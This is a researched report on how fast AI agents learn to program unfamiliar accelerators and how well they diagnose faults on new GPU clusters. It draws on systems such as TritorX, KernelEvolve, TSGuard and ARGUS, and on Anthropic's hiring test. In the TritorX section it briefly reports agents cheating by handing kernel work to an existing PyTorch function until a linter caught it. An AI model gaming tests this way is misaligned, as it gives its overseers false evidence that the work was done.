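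The players' search times suggest a simpler explanation for part of the effect. Everyone noticed the familiar checkmate first and then looked for a shorter one. Those who failed to find it gave up after eight or nine seconds. When the familiar solution was blocked, Candidate Masters needed an average of 120 seconds to find the shorter one. They may have missed it at first largely because they already had an answer that worked and stopped looking too soon.

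A quick fix or a plausible explanation can end the investigation of a cluster fault too early. If a reboot clears an error, the job resumes and nobody has an immediate reason to look further. Titan's staff had a reasonable explanation for one double-bit error and returned the GPU to service. Experience with hardware can mislead engineers in the same way. On early GB200 racks, a bad contact was an obvious explanation for NVLink failures, but the firmware caused some of them.

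The Grand Masters' results support the value of experience. Like everyone else, they saw the familiar solution first, but they still found the better one within seconds. Only six Grand Masters took part, though the trend across all four groups is clear. It is less clear who their equivalent would be in a data centre. Engineers have little time to master a machine that a new generation replaces after a year, but they can spend decades working on electronics or cooling.

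Chess also differs from a hardware change because its rules stay the same. Bilalić and colleagues describe a closer comparison, an experiment in which Frensch and Sternberg had bridge players compete against a computer under altered rules. Deep changes to the game's structure hurt the experts more than the novices, while changes to its appearance hurt the novices more. The experts still played better overall. Bilalić and colleagues object that the result is weak evidence about true expertise, because bridge experts are not experts in the altered game. But an engineer who moves from H100 servers to an NVL72 rack is in much the same position, so the experiment is more relevant here than to their own question.

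Experts may be able to avoid some of this inflexibility. In *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility* (2010), Dane calls very stable ways of thinking about a field "cognitive entrenchment" and proposes that it depends on a person's working environment and focus of attention as well as on expertise. His article is theoretical and includes no experiment of its own. If Dane is right, engineers who have worked on several kinds of accelerator should adapt to the next one more easily than those who have spent the same number of years on a single kind.

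## How quickly can AI agents learn to program an unfamiliar accelerator?

AI agents can write correct kernels within hours for a chip that has almost no public code, as long as they can compile and test each attempt. Fast kernels take longer, and the chip's instruction manual seems to matter more for speed than for correctness. All of this evidence comes from programs that run on a single chip, where a test takes little time and compute.

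### Write, compile, test, revise

Most of these agents work in a loop. *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes one called TritorX, which writes kernels for MTIA, an accelerator Meta designs for its own data centres. The language model starts with three worked examples and PyTorch's description of one operation, such as adding two tables of numbers. It then writes a kernel in Meta's dialect of Triton.

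A linter first checks the kernel for forbidden or unsupported code. The system then compiles the kernel, runs it on an MTIA chip and compares the output with that of PyTorch's own version on an ordinary processor. If a step fails, the model gets the error message, the debugger's record of the crash or a summary of the wrong numbers, and tries again. It has three attempts per operation, each with up to 15 tries. Systems that aim for speed also time each correct kernel and use a profiler to find what slows it down.

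The loop suits a new chip because the feedback comes from the chip and its compiler, so nobody needs to have programmed the chip before. MTIA, for example, can only load data that is aligned to 32-byte boundaries in memory. A model that has only seen GPU code may not know this, but Meta's compiler gives a detailed error message, and the model can correct the kernel on its next try. A person could learn the same way but couldn't work on 200 chips at once, as TritorX did. TritorX finished 95% of a run over 568 operations in two hours, and the rest took another six to eight hours.

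The tools in effect contained much of the chip's documentation. Meta's engineers had written the error messages, and the linter listed which parts of Triton the chip supports. The linter also caught cheating, in which a kernel passed the work to an existing PyTorch function. Without the linter, the success rate of the weaker of two models fell from 55% to 49%.

### How many kernels come out right?

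TritorX used two open-weight models. In a single run, Meta's Code World Model solved 55% of the operations and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B solved 72%. An operation counted as solved only if its kernel passed every test for it, and there were more than 20,000 tests across all operations. Hammond and colleagues pooled many runs and got correct kernels for 481 of the 568 operations, or 85%. Pooling helps because a model's output varies from run to run. A second run raised Code World Model's total to 64%.

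Meta also tested the system on a future MTIA generation that existed only as a simulator. GPT-OSS solved 73% of the operations in one run, almost the same share as on the real chip. The change of generation seems to have barely affected the agent's success rate, presumably because the programming language stayed much the same. Meta's chip and compiler engineers received the list of failures early enough to act on it.

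A later Meta system has a higher success rate, but it was tested on easier operations, so the two rates are not directly comparable. The July 2026 revision of *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that the system produced correct kernels for all 160 of the fairly simple operations tested on each of three chips: Nvidia's H100, AMD's MI350 and the newer MTIA v3. The system can also use stronger models, including Claude 4.5 and GPT-5, and it searches a library of more than 100 documents about the chips.

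Results on other chips are more mixed. With Claude Opus 4.8, *NKI-Agent* (2026) passed 77% of 150 kernel tasks on Amazon's Trainium 1. *Contour* (2026) tested agents on two emerging accelerators, Gemmini and PLENA. The agents had to write each chip's native code using its instruction-set documents and feedback from a simulator, and they produced a correct kernel in only 17 of 38 cases. They spent most of their effort working out what the instructions did and repairing illegal code.

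The level of the language probably explains part of the difference. Triton handles details such as memory access patterns automatically, while in native code the programmer has to handle them. *Contour* proposes that the agent choose among settings the compiler has identified as legal and let the compiler generate the native code. A chip maker that wants agents to learn its machine quickly could therefore start by building a good compiler, which would also help human programmers.

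### What does the manual add?

Without documents or feedback, a model depends on what it learned in training. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-5.2 wrote simple kernels, given a few examples and four tries per task. The model solved 92% of the tasks in CUDA and 14% in Ascend C, the language of Huawei's Ascend accelerators, which has little public code. Because the tasks were the same, most of the difference must come from how well the model knew each language and the chip it runs on.

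Documentation can close part of this gap. The same paper cites an experiment with Pallas, a sparsely documented kernel language from Google, in which curated documentation raised the share of correct attempts from 5.8% to 37.3% with the same search procedure. Most attempts still failed, but an agent that can test its work needs only one correct attempt.

Developers of agents for Ascend have come to rely on such material. *AgenticCANN* (2026) supplies it in levels, from the general programming model up to complete kernels known to work. In *Beyond Experience*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain that trial and error can't fully replace this material because an agent remembers only what it has tried, and it rarely tries unfamiliar mechanisms. An agent can learn from an error message that it has misused an instruction, but not that a faster one exists. The Ascend systems are hard to rank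 because, as *CANN Bench* (2026) points out, they had no common test until recently.

The most direct test of learning from documentation used a chip that doesn't train AI models. In *Toward Agentic AI for the 6G Physical Layer*, Mittag, Brechtel and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5 program an NXP radio signal processor with 16 kilobytes of data memory and no unit for decimal arithmetic on single numbers. The agent wrote twelve kernels, all of which ran on the real chip. The researchers then repeated the work for two of the algorithms with less documentation.

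Without the manuals, the agent still produced correct kernels, but they were 2.2 times slower on one algorithm and 1.8 times slower on the other. It used 0.71 and 1.07 times as many tokens, respectively, as it did with the manuals. It mostly wrote C, whereas with the manuals it wrote assembly code, which controls the chip's instructions directly. On the simpler algorithm, every version of the agent found the main mathematical shortcut by itself, solving four small systems of equations instead of one large one. That shortcut follows from the structure of the problem, so the agent could find it without knowing the chip.

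Mittag and colleagues also had notes from the agent's earlier work on the chip. On the simpler algorithm, an agent with only the manuals wrote a slightly faster kernel (16,728 clock cycles) than one with both the manuals and the notes (18,111). This is weak evidence against the value of accumulated experience, because the researchers ran each condition once, and even the agents without documentation could see some of NXP's example assembly. The notes were still useful for checking the manual, since two of the 61 facts that the agent established by measurement contradicted it.

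*KernelEvolve* states that without MTIA documents, models write ordinary GPU code that fails to compile or gives wrong results. This seems to conflict with the results for TritorX, which solved most operations without a hardware manual, probably because it got the same information a piece at a time from its examples, linter and error messages. Its kernels also only had to be correct, and a simple program is often enough for that.

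### Speed against expert code

Three projects show how fast agents' kernels can be: *KernelEvolve*; *AccelOpt* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which covers Amazon's Trainium; and *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which covers work on attention kernels at Nvidia.

| Source | Chip | Models | Knowledge supplied | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *KernelEvolve* | MTIA v3 | Claude 4.5, GPT-5 or Meta's own | manuals, tuning guides, sample code | a convolution 6.5 times as fast as PyTorch's | hours instead of weeks |
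| Zhang and colleagues | Trainium 2 | GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3-Coder | no expert tuning recipes | average share of peak speed up from 45% to 59% on 14 kernels | – |
| Chen and colleagues | B200 | Claude Opus 4.6 | manuals, chip specifications, FlashAttention-4's code | up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 | 7 days |

The largest speedup in the table, for *KernelEvolve*'s convolution on MTIA, is the least impressive. On an H100, its version of the same convolution was only 2.3 times as fast as PyTorch's. The gain was bigger on MTIA largely because that chip's standard software is less mature and left more to improve. The kernel was also specialised for the sizes that Meta uses. On a much larger input, the H100 version took 58% longer than PyTorch's.

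Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each kernel with the hardware's theoretical top speed. They also gave their agents a memory of earlier successes and failures, which affected the cost of the search but did not significantly improve the best kernels once the agents had made enough attempts. Many attempts can apparently make up for a lack of experience when each test is inexpensive.

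Code that specialists have tuned for one chip is harder to beat. *KernelShift* (November 2026) tested agents on Arm processors, which are general-purpose chips. The best agents nearly doubled the speed of llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models. But the best agent's code averaged only 0.70 times the vendor's speed on six kernels from a specialised vendor library, though it was faster on two of them.

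Nvidia's result shows that an agent can sometimes write faster code than specialists. Chen and colleagues let their agent work unsupervised for a week. It explored more than 500 ideas and kept 40 successive versions of an attention kernel. The final version was up to 3.5% faster than the one in cuDNN, Nvidia's own library. On shorter texts without causal masking (the rule that a token can't use later tokens), it was no faster than cuDNN or FlashAttention-4.

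One of the agent's improvements was to divide registers differently among groups of threads. Its kernel had given 192 to each of the eight groups that calculate softmax, 80 to each of the four that rescale the output and 48 to each of the other four, as FlashAttention-4 does. Measurements showed that the rescaling groups had too few and were moving values to slower memory, while the softmax groups had more than they needed. The agent changed the division to 184, 88 and 56, which kept the total at 2,048 and made attention without masking 2.1% faster.

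The experiment is weak evidence of how an agent would have done when Blackwell was new, because by March 2026 human engineers had spent months on FlashAttention-4 and cuDNN, and the agent could read FlashAttention-4's source code. Stashuk, Yu and Shah's kernel also beat FlashAttention-4, so there was still room for improvement. The agent needed only another 30 minutes to adapt its kernel to grouped-query attention, a common variant, which suggests that an agent can quickly reuse its own work on the same chip.

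*A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* comes closer to a cold start. It describes a team that entered a 2026 competition to speed up three parts of a language model on RNGD, a FuriosaAI accelerator that has its own recent programming language. In 12 days the team's agents made these parts 3.75, 11.2 and 19.2 times as fast as the official starting versions, and the team came 7th out of 79. The ranking is more informative than the speedups, but it doesn't compare agents with people, since rival teams may have used agents too.

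People often still guide the work. In *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), Claude Opus models wrote every line of two attention kernels, one for Hopper and one for Blackwell, but human researchers steered them throughout. Agents can do all the coding for a chip while still needing someone who knows what to ask.

### Anthropic's hiring test

Anthropic has compared its models with job applicants at programming a fictional accelerator, which runs in simulation. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (Hume) describes the take-home test, which the company has used since early 2024 to hire performance engineers. Applicants receive a program for the accelerator and try to make it run in fewer clock cycles. More than 1,000 people have completed the test, and some of those Anthropic hired went on to bring up its Trainium cluster.

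The simulated chip resembles a TPU. Programmers manage its fast memory themselves, one instruction can work on many numbers at once, and several units can run different operations in the same cycle. The task is to follow many paths through a decision tree in parallel. Hume avoided a deep-learning task so that applicants wouldn't need specialist knowledge.

By May 2025, more than half of the applicants would have scored higher by handing the whole test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost everyone within the four-hour limit. Hume wrote a harder version that started where Opus 4 began to struggle, and cut the time limit to two hours. Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human result on that version. The table gives scores on the second version, where fewer cycles are better.

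| Model | Working conditions | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | many hours with extra computing | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ordinary session | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours with extra computing | 1,579 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours with extra computing | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | many hours with an improved setup | 1,363 |

The best human score in two hours was about 1,790, by someone who used Claude 4 heavily. When Hume wrote in early 2026, the best human solution with no time limit was still well ahead of every Claude result. Newer models have since come out, so this may no longer be true.

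The time limit favours the model. Applicants usually spend about half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem, while Claude passed Anthropic's hiring threshold in less than one hour. An engineer with months to work on a real new chip would lose much less from reading slowly.

Opus 4.5 also needed help in its ordinary session. It concluded, as most applicants do, that memory bandwidth made further progress impossible, so it stopped early. After Hume told it what cycle count was achievable, it found the trick it had missed. Nobody can give such a hint when a real chip is new, but calculating the hardware's theoretical peak can show that there is room for improvement.

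### A new machine or a familiar puzzle?

The simulated accelerator was new to Claude, but public code and papers discuss all of its main features, and the decision-tree problem is a variation on a classic one. Hume's attempts to replace the test suggest how much Claude's familiarity with the material matters.

The first replacement was based on a difficult problem from Hume's own work, which was to rearrange data in a TPU's registers without conflicts between memory banks. Opus 4.5 solved it when given more time to think. Hume concluded that engineers on many platforms had struggled with such conflicts, so the model had plenty of examples to draw on.

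The second replacement used puzzles with a tiny, very restrictive instruction set, inspired by programming games in which a chip may hold only about ten instructions. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle Hume gave it, and colleagues who had not designed the puzzles could still outperform the model. Anthropic adopted this version, though Hume regretted that it no longer resembled the job.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) follows a similar principle, using five obscure programming languages that have 340 to 60,000 times fewer public code repositories than Python. The languages also have almost no commercial value, so AI developers have little reason to train models on them. AI companies do, however, want their models to write accelerator code well.

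The original hiring test therefore mainly measures how well someone can apply known techniques to a new arrangement of familiar parts. It is still useful evidence, because most real accelerators are also new arrangements of familiar parts. The odd instruction set may be harder to program than any chip a company would sell. The test that used it also differed in other ways, including the type of puzzle and the lack of debugging tools, so we can't attribute the failure to the instruction set alone.

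Real chips sometimes depart from the usual pattern. Ordinary calculations were extremely slow on the NXP processor because it lacked an arithmetic unit, and Fable 5 coped with this. But the agent had manuals, a simulator that matched the real chip's cycle counts exactly, and time to take measurements. A chip with both an unusual design and poor documentation is harder to program, as Ascend C was for GPT-5.2.

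### What a single chip can't test

A kernel that passes its tests may still cause trouble in a training job. In Beam's training, one kernel interfered with NCCL, which an agent timing that kernel alone on one chip would not have noticed. A working kernel also needs further steps before anyone can use it. *CANNBot-CAKE* (2026), from Huawei, requires each kernel to build, install, connect to Python, match a reference and run on real hardware.

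The tests can also be wrong. In the NXP project, a script that should have tried each kernel on many inputs skipped some of them because software was missing, and then reported success. In *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, Shen, Huang and Dong (2026) warn that passing tests proves correctness only for the cases the tests cover.

A cluster also gives an agent far fewer chances to learn. Nvidia's agent explored a new idea about every 20 minutes for a week. Beam's training had about 36 interruptions a week, and nobody could choose which fault came next. Engineers would need more than two months to confirm by experiment a fix for the GB200's 67-day driver hang, unless they could speed up the counter behind it. An agent can't make up for that with more attempts, because each one keeps a machine busy for the whole period.

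Researchers have concentrated on tasks with quick feedback. Shen and colleagues find that most work on language models for AI infrastructure deals with building things such as chip designs, kernels and compilers. Little of it covers checkpointing or handling slow machines, which take up much of a training team's time.

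## Can AI agents diagnose faults on machines with no incident history?

AI agents can probably diagnose some faults on a machine without an incident history, but no published study seems to have tested this directly. The agents with the best-documented results rely on records of past incidents. Monitoring software can find a slow or stuck GPU without such records by comparing it with its neighbours, but engineers still do most of the work of finding the cause.

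### Matching and reasoning

An agent can diagnose a fault by finding a past incident with similar symptoms and proposing the same cause. It can also reason from the manuals, the cluster layout and live telemetry, and test each possible cause in turn. On a new machine it has to use the second method, because the only recorded incidents come from older machines and may lead it to the wrong cause.

Matching works well on familiar errors, even without an AI model. In *GPUAlert*, Agarwal and Ekbal (2026) describe a program that checks the log of a failed training job against 15 text patterns, from the most specific to the most general, and reports the first match. On 12 kinds of failure that they produced on a V100, its F1 score was 0.997, where 1 means no missed or wrong identifications. It also correctly classified 23 of 24 logs from public issue trackers. But if a message fits none of the specific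 patterns, the program reports a general one, such as "runtime error", and advises the user to read the log.

### What if the fault isn't in the records?

In *TSGuard*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025) combined matching and reasoning in a diagnostic system for Microsoft's Azure cloud. They collected 778 incidents from April 2023 to March 2024, built the system's knowledge from the first 570 and tested it on the last 208. The system used GPT-4o, which is now an old language model.

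TSGuard first retrieves the five most similar past incidents. The model selects at most two, and the system runs test scripts to check for the same causes. If the tests don't confirm a cause, the model searches a tree of 97 detailed fault types. It chooses the most likely branches, runs the tests attached to them and backtracks when the results don't fit. If this search finds no cause, the model uses the results so far to suggest others, without running new tests.

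Matching alone resolved 51.4% of the incidents. The tree raised the total to 84.0%, and the final stage raised it to 86.3%. On average, the final stage resolved about five of the roughly 33 incidents that reached it. That stage comes closest to what an agent would have to do on a new machine, though the incidents that reached it were the hardest ones and not necessarily new kinds of fault.

Yang and colleagues also simulated unknown faults by deleting entries from the tree.

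| Deleted fault type | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted InfoROM (a small memory on the GPU card that holds its settings) | 100% | 75% |
| Illegal memory access by a program | 100% | 93.8% |
| Version mismatch between a virtual machine and its host | 42.5% | 0% |

The model could still identify the two simple faults, probably because their error messages nearly name the cause. The version mismatch produces several misleading symptoms, and the model never found it without the entry. A new accelerator generation would be a harder test, because in this test all of Azure's other fault types and test scripts stayed in place, and GPT-4o had probably been trained on public discussions of similar faults.

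A newer model would probably do better. In the same study, OpenAI's o1-preview got 62.0% of the incidents right from the users' descriptions alone. GPT-4o, a weaker model, got 48.1% right when it could also see similar past incidents but could not run tests. Because the models differ, the comparison doesn't measure how much the past incidents helped.

Some of the missing knowledge was specific to Azure. One user's job failed with a message that it could not open a network device called mlx5_1. GPT-4o said the hardware might be broken and suggested checking it with a standard InfiniBand tool. But on that type of virtual machine, mlx5_1 is an Ethernet device that the job should not have been using, and the tool doesn't work inside containers even when nothing is wrong. The on-call engineers knew that mlx5_1 was the Ethernet device. An accurate description of the machine's layout could have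 given an agent the same information, but a cloud provider may not have written one yet for a new machine.

### How long does a machine stay without a history?

A cluster starts building a history as soon as someone diagnoses its first fault. For each category of fault, Yang and colleagues divided the year's incidents by the number of distinct fault types. The inverse of that ratio is the share of incidents that were the first of their type that year.

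| Category | Incidents per fault type | Share that were the first of their type |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | 8.78 | 11% |
| Networking | 3.15 | 32% |
| System software | 2.34 | 43% |

If a new cluster followed the same pattern, an agent with a record of every diagnosis could match almost nine in ten of the first year's GPU incidents to an earlier one. The share would be lower in the first weeks, and a new generation may well have more kinds of fault than Azure's established machines. The calculation also assumes that somebody diagnosed each fault correctly the first time. On early GB200 racks, for example, recording a firmware bug as a backplane fault would have misled everyone who looked up the record later.

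Turning records into a usable form takes little time. GPT-4o labelled 775 incident tickets in about a minute for $7.79, and three senior engineers agreed with 48 of the 50 labels they checked. All the automated work, including the search index and the tree, took about nine minutes and cost less than $18. Engineers then had to choose a test for each fault type by hand. An agent could therefore almost immediately use a logbook like the one Beam's engineers kept, as long as the entries gave confirmed causes.

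### Comparing a GPU with its neighbours

A team can find faulty hardware in a synchronous job without any incident history, because thousands of GPUs do nearly identical work. Salpekar and colleagues describe a tool that Meta uses when a job hangs. It collects data from the collective library on every GPU and builds a graph of which operations are waiting for which others. The operation at the end of the graph is the one blocking the job. The analysis takes less than five seconds, even on 32,000 GPUs, and Meta tested it by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures. The tool contains no language model and relies on the order of operations in the job, which the team already knows on a new machine.

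Slow GPUs are harder to find than stuck ones. Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, describe a system that Tencent has run for more than six months on a cluster of over 10,000 GPUs. ARGUS records how long each kernel takes, how long each phase of a training step takes, and what the program on the ordinary processor is doing. For each kernel, it groups similar durations together and keeps only the count, the median and the 99th percentile of each group. From these it reconstructs F(x), the share of a kernel's runs on one GPU that took no longer than x. The distance between GPUs a and b is the area between their two curves:

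W(a, b) = ∫ |F_a(x) − F_b(x)| dx

If a kernel always takes 10 milliseconds longer on one GPU than on another, the distance is 10 milliseconds. ARGUS calculates each GPU's average distance D from the others that have the same role in the job, and flags the GPU if

D > Q₃ + α(Q₃ − Q₁)

where Q₁ and Q₃ are the quartiles of D across those GPUs and α sets the sensitivity. Nothing in the formula refers to the past. Zhou and colleagues deliberately chose a grouping method that needs no historical data or warm-up period, so the comparison could work on a cluster's first day.

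They describe five cases from production.

| GPUs in the job | Symptom | Did ARGUS raise an alert? | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 4,000 | Steps slowed from 4 to over 200 seconds | Yes | GPUs that calculated too slowly |
| about 500 | Steady speed, but lower than expected | Yes | Faulty PCIe links in two machines |
| about 4,000 | Lower speed than expected | No | One slow GPU |
| about 4,000 | Short, extreme delays | Yes | FlashAttention compiling code during training |
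| about 10,000 | Steps slowed from 30 to over 90 seconds | Yes | Eight GPUs that calculated too slowly |

In the case without an alert, one GPU took 173 milliseconds for a calculation that took its peers 92. The job trained on images of different sizes, and size alone could change the time by a factor of two or three, so the software did not treat the difference as significant. An engineer noticed the difference on a dashboard and traced it to the slow GPU.

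The FlashAttention delays show how an engineer can diagnose an unfamiliar fault from telemetry. A calculation that normally took up to 160 milliseconds once took 6,303 milliseconds, but the GPU was idle for most of that time. This suggested that the delay came from the CPU, and messages in the training log mentioned compilation. A recent version of FlashAttention compiles its code the first time it runs on a new input size, and every restart had deleted the compiled code. The engineers ended the delays by saving the code to disk and compiling it in advance for the likely sizes. An agent with the same traces and FlashAttention's documentation could plausibly have followed the same steps.

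Comparing GPUs with one another can miss a fault that slows them all equally, because none stands out. The SMMU problem on the GB200 was probably of this kind, and Nvidia's engineers found it by comparing the customer's system with a faster reference system. The first customer to install a new generation may have no reference system.

### Where do language models come in?

ARGUS detects faults without a language model, but Tencent is trying out agents to diagnose the faults it finds. The agents receive the alerts, the layout of the job and records of past faults, call diagnostic tools over several rounds and write a report. Zhou and colleagues say that in early use the agents cut the average diagnosis from tens of minutes to minutes, but don't say how many incidents this covers or how often the agents were right. Engineers still confirm the causes. Because the agents had records of past faults,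 we can't tell from this result how well they would do without them.

In their November 2026 survey, Shen and colleagues call TSGuard the most direct evidence that language models can diagnose faults in AI clusters, and treat ARGUS as a source of data for future agents. They list few other systems for this purpose. One is a 2024 cluster diagnosis agent that retrieves documents and reasons in structured steps. Another, ASAP, uses measurements, the chip's theoretical limits and a store of past optimisations to work out whether computation, memory or communication is limiting a TPU training job.

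| System | Uses past faults | Uses live tests or telemetry | Uses a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUAlert | Yes, as fixed patterns | No, only the job's log | No |
| TSGuard | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta's tool for hung jobs | No | Yes | No |
| ARGUS, detection | No | Yes | No |
| ARGUS, trial agents | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of these systems combines a language model with live telemetry and also works without data on past faults, as a system for a new machine would have to. It should be possible to build such a system, since an agent could start from the output of Meta's tool or ARGUS and read the manuals for the suspected part. But Shen and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a diagnostic system developed on one cluster works on another, even when the hardware is the same. They also note that researchers have tested diagnoses on real incidents in AI clusters but not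 the repairs that should follow. Yang and colleagues limited TSGuard to diagnosis because they considered unsupervised repairs too risky.

### A test of transfer from web services

Companies have used automated diagnosis on ordinary web services for years. In *Beyond Microservices*, Scheinert, Becker and colleagues (2026) tested whether 24 such methods also work on GPU machines. The methods are statistical programs and the machines were running an already trained language model, so the test did not cover AI agents or training jobs. It is still useful because it applied established methods to a kind of system they were not designed for.

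The researchers ran a small language model on four A100s and caused four kinds of fault, 30 times each. Each method had to identify which of six software components was at fault. The faulty component was always one of three workers, taken in turn, so a method that always picked the same worker would have been right a third of the time.

| Fault | Accuracy of NSigma, one of the better methods | Best accuracy of any method |
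|---|---|---|
| Overloaded processor | 100% | 100% |
| Memory leak | 70% | 80% |
| Network delay | 93% | 93% |
| Throttled GPU | 17% | 37% |

Some methods therefore transferred well to faults that also occur on web servers, but none could reliably find a slow GPU. Scheinert and colleagues had cut the GPU's power limit from 300 to 150 watts, which slowed the model's answers. The telemetry included GPU utilisation, but this hardly changed because it measures whether the GPU is busy, not how fast it works. Clock speed or power draw would probably have exposed the fault. An agent that knew this could have asked for those readings, whereas the 24 methods could only analyse the data they received.

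When the researchers looked more closely at the mistakes of six methods, they found that five often blamed the gateway, which passes users' requests to the workers, because delays became visible there. People make the same mistake. In Tencent's 10,000-GPU case, operators scheduled a network repair after a separate monitoring system reported that a server's network port was down. But ARGUS had recorded the slowdown in calculations that don't use the network, and replacing the affected servers restored the speed.

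### Models that help debug their own training

OpenAI also reported in February 2026 that its research team had used Codex, its coding agent, "to monitor and debug the training run" for GPT-5.3-Codex, and that this included infrastructure problems. The company trained that model on GB200 racks, so agents were already helping with training on a recent accelerator generation.

The announcement doesn't specify what the faults were, how many Codex solved, or what the engineers did themselves. Codex may have been diagnosing hardware faults, software bugs or both. The GB200 was also no longer new, so Nvidia and OpenAI had experience with it.

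OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of the model on 41 real bugs from the company's internal research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 of the 41. This is strong evidence that a model can find difficult faults by searching through a large amount of code and experimental results.

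It is much weaker evidence about new hardware. OpenAI writes that many debugging tasks involve searching a lot of information but "do not require novel infrastructure". A loose connector or a firmware bug might leave no trace in the files that a model can search. OpenAI also stopped using an older test, OPQA, partly because some of its problems were unsolvable under the test conditions. Engineers on a new cluster can have the same problem if nobody recorded the reading that would have identified the fault.

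The system card also describes a test where the model speeds up the training of a small language model on one H100. OpenAI cautions that success on this test does not show that the model can run training at the largest scale. In another test, the model writes kernels for OpenAI's own accelerator, and OpenAI reports strong results. Like the other kernel-writing results, these come from a task where the model can quickly check each attempt.

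### Is the telemetry there to be read?

The case for using agents on new machines depends on the machines recording what went wrong, and some of the most useful data may be missing by default. According to Google Cloud, Nvidia's standard bug report for Blackwell GPUs leaves out the physical state of the NVLink connections, the values of the GPU's internal registers, and raw diagnostic data from the firmware. To include them, the operator has to install a separate package, Nvidia Firmware Tools. The bug report script then adds the data automatically and takes about two minutes to run.

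An agent that has read Google Cloud's page and has permission to install software can easily close this gap, but it can't recover data from an earlier fault. If someone resets a GPU before producing the full report, the state of the failed connection may be gone. A team therefore benefits most from learning this before its first fault.

Error codes don't cover every fault either. *From Detection to Recovery* relies mainly on XID codes to detect failures and leaves out faults that don't produce one, because finding those would require separate monitoring. The faulty PCIe links that ARGUS found on the 500-GPU job slowed training without any visible disturbance or error code, so reading error codes faster would not have revealed them.

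On rented machines, the evidence about a fault is split between the customer and the cloud provider. Yang and colleagues point out that Azure customers can't inspect the hardware directly, while Microsoft can't see the settings of a customer's job. One customer had an XID 119 error, which indicates a GSP timeout. Rebooting cleared the error, as it would have on Delta's A100s, but the error came back when training resumed. The cause was a mismatch between the CUDA driver versions in the customer's software and in the virtual machine. An agent with access to only one side's evidence might have kept blaming the GPU.

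More measurement can also create problems. Zhou and colleagues left two common profilers running throughout a training job. PyTorch's profiler slowed each step by 20–44% and eventually used up the memory. With Nvidia's Nsight Systems, the job produced invalid numbers at the tenth step on 8 GPUs and hung on 32, though it ran normally without the profiler. On an unfamiliar machine, an engineer or agent could easily mistake these effects for hardware faults. ARGUS, by comparison, slows training by less than 2%.

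A language model also can't read everything that a cluster records. ARGUS collects 10.6 megabytes per GPU at every step, or about 106 gigabytes on 10,000 GPUs. Its summaries still come to about 190 megabytes per step, far too much to give to a model at once. Ordinary software has to narrow the search to a few GPUs before an agent's reading speed helps.

Even a small amount of irrelevant data can make a model's diagnoses less accurate. Yang and colleagues ran all of their test scripts for each incident and gave GPT-4o the complete results. Its average F1 score across fault types was 0.427, compared with 0.816 for TSGuard, which chose its tests step by step. GPT-4o gave weight to small random variations and missed the important results. Running every test also took 830 seconds per incident, compared with 304 for TSGuard.

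### How much does fast reading help?

Agents can read long documents much faster than people. In that one minute of labelling, GPT-4o read about 1.2 million tokens of instructions and tickets, which would take a person roughly 60 hours. Nobody seems to have published a similar measurement for Nvidia's error catalogue, but the procedure for decoding XID 144 to 150 follows fixed rules, so an agent could write a script for it on the day Nvidia publishes the catalogue. The script would then decode each error almost instantly. An engineer could write it too, but would probably need hours or days to read the documentation and test the script.

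An agent that decodes an error learns only what Nvidia knew when it wrote the catalogue. If a new firmware bug produces a familiar code, the catalogue may recommend replacing a healthy part. The agent then has to notice that the repair didn't work and look for another cause. No published test has measured how well agents do this on new hardware.

Reading also takes only part of the time spent on an incident. Half of the Azure incidents took more than 52.5 hours to resolve. Yang and colleagues attribute the delays largely to vague reports, messages between customers and engineers, and manual tests. An agent that runs the right tests immediately could save much of that time, but replacing a backplane would still take nine hours or more.

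### People against agents on a new machine

No published test appears to compare engineers and AI agents on a newly installed accelerator generation, so existing results allow only indirect comparisons. The incidents that TSGuard failed to solve had taken people a median of 123 hours to resolve, more than twice the median for all incidents, so the same incidents seem to have been hard for both people and the agent. OpenAI's test contains only bugs that its researchers eventually fixed, 41 in all, so the researchers have a perfect score by design. The test leaves out bugs that no person could solve, some of which an agent might have solved.

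A fair comparison would give agents and people the same manuals, telemetry and access to technicians, and count wrongly replaced parts as well as the time to a correct diagnosis. Researchers could replay the first weeks of a real cluster from its logs, but the logs contain results only for the tests that someone ran at the time, so no one could try a better test. Researchers could instead cause faults on a new cluster during bring-up, as Meta did to test its tool for hung jobs. Agents and people could then run any test, but only on faults that the researchers already know how to cause.
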